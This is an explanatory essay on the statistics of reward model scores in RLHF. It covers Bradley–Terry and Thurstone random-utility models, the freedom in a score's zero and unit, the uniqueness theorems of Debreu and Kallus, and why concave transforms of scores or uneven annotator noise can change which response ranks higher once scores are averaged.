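# What Bradley–Terry and random-utility reward scores measure, and what a concave transform of them means

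## What is a reward model score, and where does its unit come from?

A reward model is a computer model that assigns a number, called a score, to a piece of text. Developers of language models build reward models because almost anyone can pick the better of two answers, but nobody can write a formula for a good one. People compare responses to the same prompt, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training then shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most preference training still uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model, to turn choices into scores.

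The statistics come from psychology. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) showed how to place handwriting samples or children's drawings on a scale using only judgments about which of two is better. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, and Cattelan's *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) lists uses of such methods that range from soft drinks and typewriter ribbons to scientific journals and moral values. McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) surveyed related models that economists developed for choices among products or ways of travelling. In all these fields, the meaning of the numbers starts to matter when someone averages them or adds them up over people, or applies a curved function to them before doing so.

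### From comparisons to scores

To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to a prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Each ranking splits into pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons, and the comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Lambert describes other projects that use five-point and eight-point scales, on which the annotator also marks how much better one response is. Developers often reduce those answers to a plain choice before fitting the reward model, which discards the annotator's report of the size of the difference.

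The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to one prompt, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to 73%. A lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Response A's score minus response B's is the natural logarithm of the odds that A is preferred to B.

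Taking the exponential of a score gives the response's worth, v(A) = exp(r(A)), and the formula turns into a simple share:

P(A beats B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)).

A response with four times the worth of another wins four out of five comparisons between them. Lambert calls worth "strength", and Cattelan uses "worth" for the score itself.

Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward model's parameters so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Where an annotator preferred a response y⁺ to a response y⁻, the loss for that comparison is

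−log P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = log(1 + exp(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))),

and training brings down the sum of these losses. Suppose annotators choose A over B in 80 of 100 comparisons. Equal scores give an average loss of 0.69. A lead of 3 for A gives 0.65, hardly an improvement, because the 20 choices that went the other way now carry a heavy loss. The minimum, 0.50, lies at a lead of 1.39, the logarithm of 4, where the predicted share matches the observed 80%.

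Hardly any real pair of responses gets a hundred labels. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning from preference strength, notes that the items in RLHF are typically unique prompt-response pairs, so developers estimate a function that can score any text rather than estimating a separate score for each item. A score difference of 1.39 in a working reward model is therefore mostly an extrapolation from similar pairs.

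### Value plus noise

Nothing in the choices themselves dictates the curve that translates 80% into 1.39. The usual justification for it is a random-utility model. Each response has a fixed value, u(A) or u(B). At the moment of judgment a random disturbance, e(A) or e(B), adds to that value, and the annotator picks the response with the larger total. The disturbance can stand for wandering attention, for a detail that the annotator notices on one day and misses on another, or, when many people label the data, for differences in taste. A wins when

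u(A) + e(A) > u(B) + e(B), or equivalently e(B) − e(A) < u(A) − u(B).

Let F(t) be the probability that the noise difference e(B) − e(A) falls below t. Then

P(A beats B) = F(u(A) − u(B)).

F is called the link function. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses this general form for reward learning in language models, with an increasing F that satisfies F(t) = 1 − F(−t), so that the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B add up to one. Different assumptions about the noise give different link functions.

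The logistic curve of Bradley and Terry follows from independent Gumbel noise. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, and the probability that a draw falls below t is exp(−exp(−t)). Write d for u(A) − u(B), and suppose that e(A) happens to equal t. Then A wins if e(B) is below t + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−(t + d))). It remains to average this over all values of t, with the Gumbel density exp(−t)·exp(−exp(−t)) as the weight. Substituting s = exp(−t) turns the average into

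∫ exp(−s(1 + exp(−d))) ds, from s = 0 to infinity, which equals 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

That is the Bradley–Terry formula with values in place of scores. *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a University of Chicago course handout, notes that the largest of several independent draws of this noise follows the same type of distribution as each draw. This is why the share formula extends easily to choices among three or more options.

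Normal noise leads to probit. If e(A) and e(B) are independent normal variables with the same standard deviation σ, their difference is also normal, with standard deviation √2·σ, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (√2·σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is Case V, the simplest of the five cases into which Thurstone divided his law. He took σ as the unit and wrote the relation in reverse: the distance between two items on the scale is 1.4142 times the normal deviate that corresponds to the observed share of judgments. The probit and logistic curves run close together over most of their range.

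Thurstone defined the psychological scale as the spacing of items that makes reactions to any one item normally distributed. He called the scale an artificial construct and did not regard the normal distribution as a discovery about the mind. The definition can still be tested, because the spacing derived from one item must agree with the spacing derived from the others.

### What the comparisons leave open

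Suppose a prompt asks how to get red wine out of a shirt and has three responses, A, B and D. Over many comparisons, A beats B 80% of the time and B beats D 75% of the time. Those are odds of 4 to 1 and 3 to 1, so the worths of A, B and D are in the ratio 12 : 3 : 1. A score is the log of a worth, so if we set D's score to zero, B scores log 3, or 1.10, and A scores log 12, or 2.48. The model also implies that A beats D in 12 of 13 comparisons, which further labels could contradict.

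| Version | A | B | D | A beats B | B beats D | A beats D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D at zero | 2.48 | 1.10 | 0 | 80% | 75% | 92% |
| 10 added to every score | 12.48 | 11.10 | 10 | 80% | 75% | 92% |
| Values and noise both doubled | 4.97 | 2.20 | 0 | 80% | 75% | 92% |
| Values doubled, noise unchanged | 4.97 | 2.20 | 0 | 94% | 90% | 99% |

Adding a constant C, such as 10, to every score changes no percentage, because the constant cancels: (r(A) + C) − (r(B) + C) = r(A) − r(B). Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the constant can also be a function of the prompt, C(x). In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a function. They prove that equivalent reward functions give the same choice probabilities, and lead to the same language model when training maximizes the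 average score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Developers using ordinary RLHF therefore have little reason to worry about the level of the scores.

Researchers set the zero point of reward scores by convention. Rafailov and colleagues mention the practice of giving the scores for each prompt a mean of zero. The InstructGPT team shifted its reward model so that responses written by the labelers scored zero on average. This shift applied one constant to the whole model, so it did not remove differences in level between prompts. Statisticians commonly make the scores sum to zero or assign zero to one chosen object. None of these conventions adds information about how good the responses are. As an illustration, Cattelan notes that two people can make identical choices among the same items even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all.

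The unit is open as well. If every value and every disturbance doubles, the response that had the larger total still has it, and the choices stay the same. Doubling the values alone does change the predictions, as the last row of the table shows. Comparisons therefore carry information about the size of value differences relative to the noise, and none about their size in any other sense. With Gumbel noise of scale s, the choice probability is

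P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)) / s)),

and the Bradley–Terry model amounts to setting s = 1, an assumption that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) states explicitly in deriving the model from a more general one. Under the random-utility reading, then, a score is r = u/s plus an arbitrary constant. One unit of score is one unit of the assumed noise scale.

In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone proposed the standard deviation of a person's fluctuating reactions to one standard item as the unit for psychological scales. Models with normally distributed noise do not all use the same unit. Cattelan fits such a model to the choices of 303 Vienna students among six business schools and puts London 0.42 ahead of Paris, in units of the standard deviation of the difference between two noise terms. In Thurstone's Case V unit, the standard deviation of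 a single noise term, the same lead is 0.60. The predicted chance that a student prefers London to Paris is 66% in both units.

Bierlaire warns in *Derivation of the logit model* that a scale still exists even when the data cannot identify it. Two groups of annotators could place the same values on the wine-stain answers while one group works in a hurry and has twice the noise. In the hurried group, A would beat B only two times in three, and a reward model fitted to that group alone would show differences half as large, although nobody in it thinks A is a smaller improvement. The fitted differences shrink toward zero as the noise grows without limit and choices approach coin flips, but they grow to infinity as the noise disappears and the better response wins every time, however small its real advantage.

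Measurement theory has names for these grades of information. An ordinal scale conveys only order, such as finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences are comparable but the zero and the unit are conventional. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. A ratio scale, such as weight, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Numbers that convey the relative sizes of differences are cardinal. If the assumed noise is right, the values in a random-utility model have at least the form of an interval scale, under conditions that uniqueness theorems make exact. Thurstone denied that a quality on his scale could be twice as strong or as good as another. Worth does have meaningful ratios, because adding a constant to all scores multiplies all worths by the same factor, but these are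 ratios of odds. If annotators pick A four times as often as B, A's worth is four times B's, but this doesn't mean that A is four times as good.

### Concave transforms

A concave transform is an increasing function g whose output rises less with each additional unit of score. The square root and the logarithm are examples for positive numbers. Because g is increasing, it never changes which of two responses ranks higher. It matters when someone averages or sums the transformed scores, because a change in a low score then affects the result more than an equal change in a high score.

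Within a single reward model, a concave function g can express diminishing returns. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses. The second is a large improvement on the first, and the third is a marginal improvement on the second, but their Bradley–Terry scores rise by equal steps. Applying g makes the second step smaller than the first. If each person has a separate score for every response, applying g to each person's score and adding the results makes a gain count for more when it goes to someone with a low score. This resembles prioritarianism, the view in ethics that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

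The freedom to choose the scores' zero and unit causes problems for both uses. Wang and colleagues note that r(x, y) + C(x) fits the comparisons exactly as well as r(x, y), but C(x) affects the result of any nonlinear function of the score. The wine-stain answers show the problem with the function they chose, g(r) = log(1 / (1 + exp(−r))). Suppose one language model always gives answer B, and another gives A half the time and D half the time. The mixture has the higher average raw score, whatever the zero and the unit. After the transform, with D at zero, always giving B has the higher average, at −0.29 against −0.39. If we subtract 10 from all three scores before applying g, the mixture has the higher average, at −8.76 against −8.90. If we instead keep D at zero and divide the values and the noise by four, the mixture is again higher, at −0.562 against −0.565. All three versions predict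 the same choices in every comparison an annotator could make, but they don't all rank the two language models the same way.

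## How much do choice probabilities reveal about the scores?

In the wine-stain example, changing only the zero and the unit of the scores changed which language model came out ahead after a concave transform. The problem would be worse if a nonlinear rescaling of the scores could explain the same choices equally well, because we couldn't tell whether a concave transform added diminishing returns or merely undid a distortion in the original scale. Whether the choices allow such a rescaling depends on what we assume about the noise and on how many comparisons we have.

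### When we know the link

Suppose we know the link function F and the exact probability that A beats B. Then we can run the link backwards:

r(A) − r(B) = F⁻¹(P(A beats B)).

Once we choose a link, the choice probability determines the score difference. A probability of 80% corresponds to a difference of 1.39 under the logistic link, and to 0.84 standard deviations of the noise difference under the normal link.

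We can find the score gap between any two responses if a chain of comparisons connects them, even if they were never compared directly. If we know how often A beats B and how often B beats D, we can add A's lead over B to B's lead over D to get A's lead over D. But if annotators compare poems with poems and recipes with recipes, and never a poem with a recipe, the labels can't determine the gap between the two groups, however many there are.

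Any comparisons beyond those the chain requires can be used to test the model. Nine responses to a prompt have 36 pairs but only 8 independent score differences, so the model predicts the other 28 percentages from the first 8, and those predictions can be wrong. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, recount an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, with a slight leaning to the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a better bicycle, with a slight leaning to the bicycle. But he chooses the better bicycle over the ordinary one without any hesitation. If "a slight leaning" means 52%, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that he makes that last choice only 54% of the time.

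Different links also predict different values for these surplus percentages. Given the 80% and 75% in the wine-stain example, the logistic link predicts that A beats D in 92.3% of comparisons, and the normal link predicts 93.5%. Even if the first two percentages were known exactly, reducing the standard error to half the 1.2-point gap would take roughly 2,000 labels on the pair A and D.

### When we don't know the link

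Now suppose we know every choice probability exactly but know nothing about the link except that it is increasing. We can no longer convert a percentage into a number of points, and can infer only that a higher percentage means a larger gap.

With only three responses, many different sets of scores can fit the same choice probabilities if the link can vary. Put D at 0 and A at 1. A beats B more often than B beats D, so the gap between B and A must be larger than the gap between D and B, but B can be anywhere between 0 and ½. The Bradley–Terry scores put it at 0.44. A mildly concave transform could move it to 0.48, and some other link would then reproduce all three percentages. Even the boy's choices fit if the pony is midway between the bicycles and the link rises steeply for gaps larger than half the distance between them.

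Adding more responses removes this freedom. Suppose a response M beats D 78% of the time and loses to A 78% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, M scores 1.24, halfway between D at 0 and A at 2.48. If we replace the scores by their square roots, D stays at 0, M moves to 1.11 and A moves to 1.58. The link would then have to give 78% for both the gap of 1.11 between M and D and the gap of 0.46 between A and M, which no increasing link can do. Under any increasing link, M's score must be halfway between those of D and A, and a strictly concave transform always moves it away from the midpoint.

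The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose that two sets of values, u and w, explain all the choices, each with its own strictly increasing link:

F(u(a) − u(b)) = G(w(a) − w(b)) for all responses a and b.

Applying the inverse of G to both sides gives

w(a) − w(b) = m(u(a) − u(b)), where m(t) = G⁻¹(F(t)).

So differences in w are an increasing function m of differences in u. Now take three responses a, b and c, and write s for u(a) − u(b) and t for u(b) − u(c). The difference u(a) − u(c) is then s + t. Differences in w add up in the same way, which gives

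m(s + t) = w(a) − w(c) = (w(a) − w(b)) + (w(b) − w(c)) = m(s) + m(t).

This is Cauchy's functional equation. If the values of u fill an interval, it holds for all s and t that fit inside the range of differences. Setting s = t gives m(2s) = 2m(s), and repeating the step gives m(qs) = q·m(s) for every fraction q that keeps qs in range. Since m is increasing, it has no room to leave the straight line between one fraction and the next. So m(s) = ks for some positive k. If we hold one response b₀ fixed, then

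w(a) = k·u(a) + constant,

which mathematicians call a positive affine function of u. The constant is the free zero and k is the free unit. A strictly concave function isn't affine, so no strictly concave transform of the scores can explain the same choices as differences, under any link at all.

The proof assumes that the same link function applies to every pair. If the noise distribution differs between responses, or if the noise in two responses is correlated, the proof no longer holds, and pairwise choices may not reveal that the assumption has failed. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices can't reveal correlations between normally distributed noise terms.

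It also assumes that the values leave no gaps. Suppose all the responses score either between 0 and 1 or between 5 and 6. Subtracting 2 from every score in the upper group doesn't change the differences within either group. It shrinks the differences between the groups from 4–6 points to 2–4 points, which is still more than any difference within a group, so a new link can reproduce every percentage. The choices therefore fix the spacing inside each group up to a common unit, but not the distance between the groups. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) raises a similar concern for models that include measured circumstances of each comparison, and illustrates it with a measurement that never falls between −2 and 2.

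### Debreu's conditions

So far we have assumed that some set of values explains the choices. The economist Gerard Debreu, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), asked when there is a function u such that P(a beats b) is at least P(c beats d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) is at least u(c) − u(d). Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, states Debreu's theorem with two conditions.

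Under the quadruple condition, if a beats b at least as reliably as c beats d, then a beats c at least as reliably as b beats d. Any model based on score differences must satisfy this condition, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) rearranges to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d).

The other is solvability. If a beats b at least 70% of the time and c at most 70% of the time, then a beats some option e exactly 70% of the time. The same holds for every other percentage strictly between 0 and 100. Solvability guarantees options like M, which fill the gaps that would otherwise leave the spacing between scores undetermined.

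Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, report a version of Debreu's result with an added continuity condition. They note that these conditions also make u unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

Data can refute the quadruple condition, whereas solvability is a requirement on the set of options that no finite set of responses meets. Ryan points out that a difference model doesn't need solvability. In his example, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the larger number wins with probability 0.75 plus a quarter of the distance between them. No option beats another with probability 0.6, so solvability fails, but the numbers themselves still work as the values in a difference model. Dana Scott showed in 1964 that the quadruple condition alone doesn't guarantee a difference model.

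Choice probabilities can't show how much better one option is when people always choose it. Davidson and Marschak consider a person who always takes six cents over five and always takes thousands of dollars over nothing. Both probabilities are 100%, so Debreu's definition makes the two differences in value equal, which Davidson and Marschak call intuitively absurd. They exclude such cases by assuming that every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. The theory is therefore least useful for reward models on pairs where one response is plainly better, such as a correct answer and the same answer with an error added.

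There is also evidence against the idea that people follow difference models. *Empirical tests of stochastic binary choice models* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment on choices between gambles. The results refuted the hypothesis that the probability of a choice rises with the strength of the preference, though they supported looser models in which the probability depends on the two utilities in some other way. Judgments of written answers may behave differently. Still, the conclusion of the uniqueness proof depends on a difference model being right, which we can't take for granted.

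### Many prompts with a few responses each

Debreu's theorem concerns one large set of options, any two of which a person might compare. In reward modeling, annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves a version of the uniqueness result for this case and uses it to train language models without assuming a link function.

His model has a true reward for each response and a single unknown link for all prompts. Suppose that some candidate scores r explain the choices as well as the true rewards r* do, in the sense that differences in r* are a nondecreasing function of differences in r. His Theorem 3 gives a condition under which

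r*(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + b(x),

where a is one number for all prompts and b(x) is a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt.

The richness condition applies to any difference s within the range of the candidate scores and any sufficiently small difference t for which s + t is also in range. For each such s and t, there must be a prompt with three responses where the first scores s above the second, the second scores t above the third, and annotators could be asked to compare any two of the three. The Cauchy equation then holds for s and t. Small values of t are enough because a larger difference is a sum of small ones.

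The prompt can differ for each choice of s and t. Kallus assumes that each prompt has only finitely many responses, so the score differences from a single prompt could not fill an interval. The prompts can fill it together because they share a link, so a choice probability of 80% stands for the same true difference in a question about wine stains as in a question about tax.

Three responses per prompt are essential because, with only two, no lead would have to equal the sum of two others. One set of scores could give leads of 1 and 2 on two prompts, another could give 1 and 1.1, and either set would fit the choices with a suitable link. The scores would only have to make A's lead over B the negative of B's lead over A. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT ranked at least four responses to each prompt, so their data contained many triples. A dataset with a single pair for each prompt contains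 none, although a reward model trained on it can still score a third response.

Kallus says the condition holds naturally when the responses are rich enough. For actual text it is an idealization, because it requires the responses to produce every score difference in an interval, and there are only countably many finite texts. If the differences were dense enough, they would leave little room for curvature, but how dense they are in a given dataset is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

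### When we have labels instead of probabilities

Developers don't observe choice probabilities. They observe labels, and often only one for each pair.

Even when the link function is known, labels determine a score difference only roughly. The lead of 1.39 estimated from 80 wins in 100 comparisons has a standard error of 0.25, so the result is also compatible with a lead of 1 or 1.8. A single label in favour of A is compatible with almost any difference, since it has a probability of 73% if A leads by 1 point and 27% if A trails by 1 point. With no other information, maximum likelihood pushes the estimated lead towards infinity.

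For a fixed list of items, *ResponseRank* gives the condition that prevents this. If each comparison is drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser, the estimates are finite and unique, up to the constant, if every item can be reached from every other by following the arrows. An item that has won all its comparisons breaks the condition, since no arrow leads to it, and so does one that has lost them all, since no arrow leaves it.

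If the link is unknown too, a finite list of responses doesn't fix the spacings between scores, even when we know the percentages exactly. Davidson and Marschak observe that ranking the n(n−1)/2 probabilities for n options gives that many inequalities between score differences, which usually confine a score to a range. The range narrows as we add responses. Suppose a series of responses runs from D up to A in eight steps, and each response beats the one below it equally often. Every difference model must space these responses evenly. With D at 0 and A at 1, B could lie anywhere between 0 and ½ when there were only three responses, but now it has to lie between three and four steps above D, or between 0.375 and 0.5. A hundred steps would locate B to within a hundredth of the distance from D to A.

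Mathematicians have studied the same narrowing in ordinal embedding, the problem of recovering the positions of points from comparisons of the distances between them. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (2015) recounts a result by Kleindessner and von Luxburg: as the points fill a region, the order of the distances determines their positions, except that the whole set can still be moved, turned or rescaled. *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (Ellenberg and Jain, 2019) proves optimal bounds on how fast this happens for points on a line.

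These results take the comparisons of distances as given, but obtaining them from preference data requires many labels. On the eight-step ladder, each response beats the one below it about 58% of the time. Measuring one such percentage with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,400 labels.

### How a neural network fills the gap

A reward model can learn from one label per pair because it computes all the scores with the same parameters, so a label on one pair also shifts the scores of other texts that the network represents similarly. If answers that cite a source win 80 of 100 comparisons, each on a different prompt, the network can learn to score answers about 1.39 higher for citing a source, even on prompts outside the training data.

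A score may be a weighted sum of measured features, such as length and politeness. For such scores, *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026) gives a condition under which choice probabilities and a known link identify the weights uniquely. The condition depends jointly on the features, any constraints on the weights, and which responses are compared. The compared responses must differ in enough independent ways. If the longer response is always more polite by an amount proportional to the difference in length, no number of labels can separate the two weights.

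With one label per pair, the size of a difference depends on which pairs the network treats as alike. Consider two possible worlds:

| | Share of pairs | Lead of the response with a source | Chance that it wins | Chance that two labels on one pair agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference everywhere | 100% | 1.39 | 80% | 68% |
| Strong preferences, most in favour | 81% | 4.6 | 99% | 98% |
| Strong preferences, the rest against | 19% | −4.6 | 1% | 98% |

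The lower two rows together describe one world. In both worlds, responses with a source win 80% of the time. If the network can't distinguish the 19% of pairs from the rest using the text, it will learn a lead of 1.39 in either world and predict new labels equally well in both. But in the world of strong preferences, that lead understates the gap in most pairs by a factor of more than three and has the wrong direction in the remaining pairs. More prompts with one label each would never reveal the difference, but a second, independent label on the same pairs would, because the two labels would agree 98% of the time in the world of strong preferences and 68% of the time in the other.

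So the uniqueness theorem doesn't guarantee the spacing of scores in a working reward model, which depends on the assumed link and on how the network generalizes. The network may well generalize sensibly, and developers can check its predictions against repeated labels. ResponseRank similarly concludes from the classical theory that comparisons between scores are meaningful only where similar training comparisons connect the items or their features.

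### Cardinal within a format

Baccelli and Mongin call a utility function *absolutely cardinal* if the only permissible changes to it are changes of zero and unit, and *relatively cardinal* if this is so only within a given format of representation. If the conditions for uniqueness hold, scores derived from choice probabilities are relatively cardinal, within a format that expresses those probabilities in terms of differences between scores.

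The wine-stain answers A, B and D have worths of 12, 3 and 1 and scores of 2.48, 1.10 and 0. The ratios of the worths give the same choice probabilities as the differences between the scores. The step from B to A is 1.26 times as large as the step from D to B in scores, but 4.5 times as large in worths. Response M, which loses to A exactly as often as it beats D, has a score halfway between theirs, but its worth of 3.46 is the geometric mean of 12 and 1.

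The same trick works for any increasing transform. Let w = g(r). Then

P(A beats B) = F(g⁻¹(w(A)) − g⁻¹(w(B))),

so the transformed scores explain the choices perfectly, provided that we undo the transform before subtracting. The functional-equation proof rules out a concave transform only when we subtract the transformed scores directly. And the score is itself a concave transform, the logarithm, of worth. Someone who took worths as the basic quantity could say that ordinary reward models already build in diminishing returns.

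We can't tell from choices whether differences or ratios are the right way to compare options. The random-utility model uses differences because noise is assumed to add to value. If we write the same model in terms of worth, the noise multiplies worth instead, and the predicted choices are identical.

Relative cardinality is still much stronger than order alone. Within the difference format, we can't square the scores or take their roots without losing the fit. Baccelli and Mongin show that the utilities economists derive from choices between lotteries have the same status. Those utilities are unique only if we represent preferences by expected utility, and an increasing function of expected utility would rank the lotteries just as well. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that decision theory will ever reach absolute cardinality. We can't infer from uniqueness whether a difference in score also measures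 how strongly someone prefers one response to another.

### Levels across prompts

The constant b(x) in Kallus's result remains free for each prompt even in the difference format, as it does under the Bradley–Terry model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the training loss therefore carries no direct information about whether a response is good in absolute terms. If the best answer about wine stains scores 2.48 and the best answer about tax scores 0.5, it doesn't follow that the wine-stain answer is better or serves its reader better.

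The labels provide no test of the level of a trained network's scores for each prompt, although the scores look comparable because the network outputs a definite level for every prompt. Those levels come from the network's starting point, its architecture and how adjustments for one prompt affect the scores for others.

Score differences are more comparable across prompts than score levels. In Kallus's result, the same factor a converts score differences into true differences on every prompt. This requires all prompts to share the same link function. If annotators were noisier on tax questions than on wine stains, each prompt would need its own unit as well as its own zero.

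Annotators would have to compare responses to different prompts to determine how the prompts' score levels relate. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) analyses such comparisons. If the link is known, the exact percentage of the time that an answer about tax is chosen over an answer about wine stains would fix the offset between those two prompts. A chain of such comparisons through all the prompts would reduce the many free constants to one. But annotators would have to decide what makes a good answer about tax better than a good answer about wine stains, and the levels would depend on the criterion they chose.

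## Can a curved scale and uneven noise explain the same choices?

The proof that choices fix the spacing of scores relied on one link function for every pair, so it assumed that annotators are equally noisy everywhere on the scale. But annotators might easily separate two poor essays and still hesitate over two excellent ones that differ by just as much. A more general model gives each pair its own spread s(a, b), a positive number that says how noisy the comparison is:

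P(a beats b) = F((u(a) − u(b)) / s(a, b)).

If s is the same for all pairs, this is the earlier model. If s can vary freely, the choices say nothing about the shape of u beyond its order. Suppose that scores r explain every choice with constant noise. Take any increasing function h, however curved, let u = h(r), and set

s(a, b) = (h(r(a)) − h(r(b))) / (r(a) − r(b)).

This spread is the average slope of h between the two scores, so dividing u(a) − u(b) by it gives r(a) − r(b), and every choice probability stays the same. Where h is steep, the values lie further apart and the noise is larger by the same factor. If two responses have equal scores, any spread gives 50%.

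### Doubling values and doubling noise

Take four responses with worths 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each beats the one below it with probability 2/3, because 2/(2 + 1), 4/(4 + 2) and 8/(8 + 4) are all 2/3. Two accounts of these choices fit equally well:

| Response | Constant noise: value | Constant noise: spread against the one below | Growing noise: value | Growing noise: spread against the one below | Chance of beating the one below |
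|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0 | – | 1 | – | – |
| Next | 0.69 | 1 | 2 | 1.44 | 67% |
| Next | 1.39 | 1 | 4 | 2.89 | 67% |
| Best | 2.08 | 1 | 8 | 5.77 | 67% |

With constant noise, every step up is the same improvement, 0.693. With growing noise, the top step is four times as large as the bottom one, but the judgments at the top are also four times as noisy. Both accounts predict the same choices for the other pairs too. For example, the best response beats the weakest 8 times in 9 under both accounts. The gap between them is 2.08 with a spread of 1 under constant noise, and 7 with a spread of 3.37 under growing noise.

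The growing noise appears if noise multiplies value instead of adding to it. An annotator's momentary impression of a response is then its value times a random factor n, and the annotator chooses a over b when

v(a)·n(a) > v(b)·n(b).

Taking logarithms of both sides doesn't change which is larger, so this is the same event as

log v(a) + log n(a) > log v(b) + log n(b).

The noise is now additive and doesn't depend on the value. A noise factor of 1.2 adds 0.2 to a value of 1 and 1.6 to a value of 8, but it adds 0.18 to the logarithm in both cases. If log n follows the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, with r = log v.

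Eisler (1965), in *The Connection Between Magnitude and Discrimination Scales*, established the corresponding result for normal noise by comparing Thurstone's Case V with a Case VI, in which impressions follow a log-normal distribution and their spread grows in proportion to magnitude. The two were "fundamentally indistinguishable" from paired comparisons. Case VI gives a log-interval scale, on which we can multiply all the values by a positive constant and raise them all to any positive power. So even a developer who was certain that the noise is multiplicative couldn't conclude that the four responses have values in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8. Squaring every impression leaves the larger one larger, but changes the values to 1, 4, 16 and 64. Taking square roots changes them to 1, 1.41, 2 and 2.83.

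A Bradley–Terry score may therefore already be a concave transform of the quantity that a developer cares about. Suppose the developer sets the weakest response's score to zero and takes the square root of the scores. If the steps between the responses are equal in helpfulness, the square root makes the bottom step count about three times as much as the top one. If the responses' helpfulness is instead 1, 2, 4 and 8, the raw score already gives a unit of helpfulness four times as much weight in the bottom step as in the top one, and the square root raises that to almost thirteen times. In the second case, the developer would have applied diminishing returns twice and could not detect this from comparisons between responses.

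### Unequal noise that choices can reveal

Some kinds of unequal noise do leave a mark on the choices. In Case III of his law, Thurstone kept independent normal noise but let each item have its own standard deviation σ, which he called its discriminal dispersion:

P(a beats b) = Φ((u(a) − u(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)).

An item with a large σ is ambiguous. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined two handwriting specimens of equal average excellence, one easy to judge and the other ambiguous, and a clearly worse specimen that is also easy to judge. When judges compare the two good specimens, they prefer each one half the time. But they prefer the clear one to the poor one perhaps 90 or 95% of the time, and the ambiguous one to the poor one only 70 or 80% of the time. No model with equal noise can produce this pattern, whatever its link function, because in such a model two items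 that split evenly have equal values and must win equally often against any third item.

Uneven noise is much harder to detect from choices when the spread simply rises with excellence. In another of Thurstone's examples, three specimens have spreads in the ratio 4 : 6 : 9. The middle one lies 4 units above the lowest, and the highest lies 6 units above the middle one. Judges notice each difference 71% of the time, although the second is 1.5 times as large as the first. Case III predicts that the highest specimen beats the lowest in 84.5% of comparisons, while Case V, which would treat the gaps as equal, predicts 86.6%. Even if we knew both 71% figures exactly, we would need more than a thousand labels on that one pair to tell the predictions apart with any confidence, and a slightly different link function could explain the discrepancy without unequal noise.

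Estimating the spreads requires at least four items. With n items there are n values and n spreads, but one item's value can serve as the zero and its spread as the unit, which leaves 2n − 2 unknowns. There are n(n − 1)/2 percentages, one for each pair of items. Three items give three percentages for four unknowns. Four items give six percentages for six unknowns, as Thurstone noted, which leaves none to test the model. Five items give ten percentages for eight unknowns, and nine responses to one prompt would give 36 percentages for 16 unknowns. Even with enough percentages, the spreads can't always be estimated, because if all the items are equally good, every percentage is 50% whatever the spreads are.

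Thurstone tested Case III on real choices in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*. He gave 250 pupils at a Chicago high school all 78 pairs of 13 nationalities and asked which they would rather associate with. Case V's predictions differed from the observed percentages by 3.6 points on average, and Case III's by 2.5. Some improvement was expected, because Case III has 12 more numbers to adjust and Thurstone measured the fit on the data he had used for estimation. He also proposed a check that doesn't depend on the overall fit. The check is to plot the normal deviates for one nationality against those for another, with a point for each nationality that both were compared with. If the two have equal spreads, the points should lie along a line with a slope of one. In his data, the best-fitting slopes differed from one. The spreads were mostly differences between pupils, since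 each pupil judged each pair only once.

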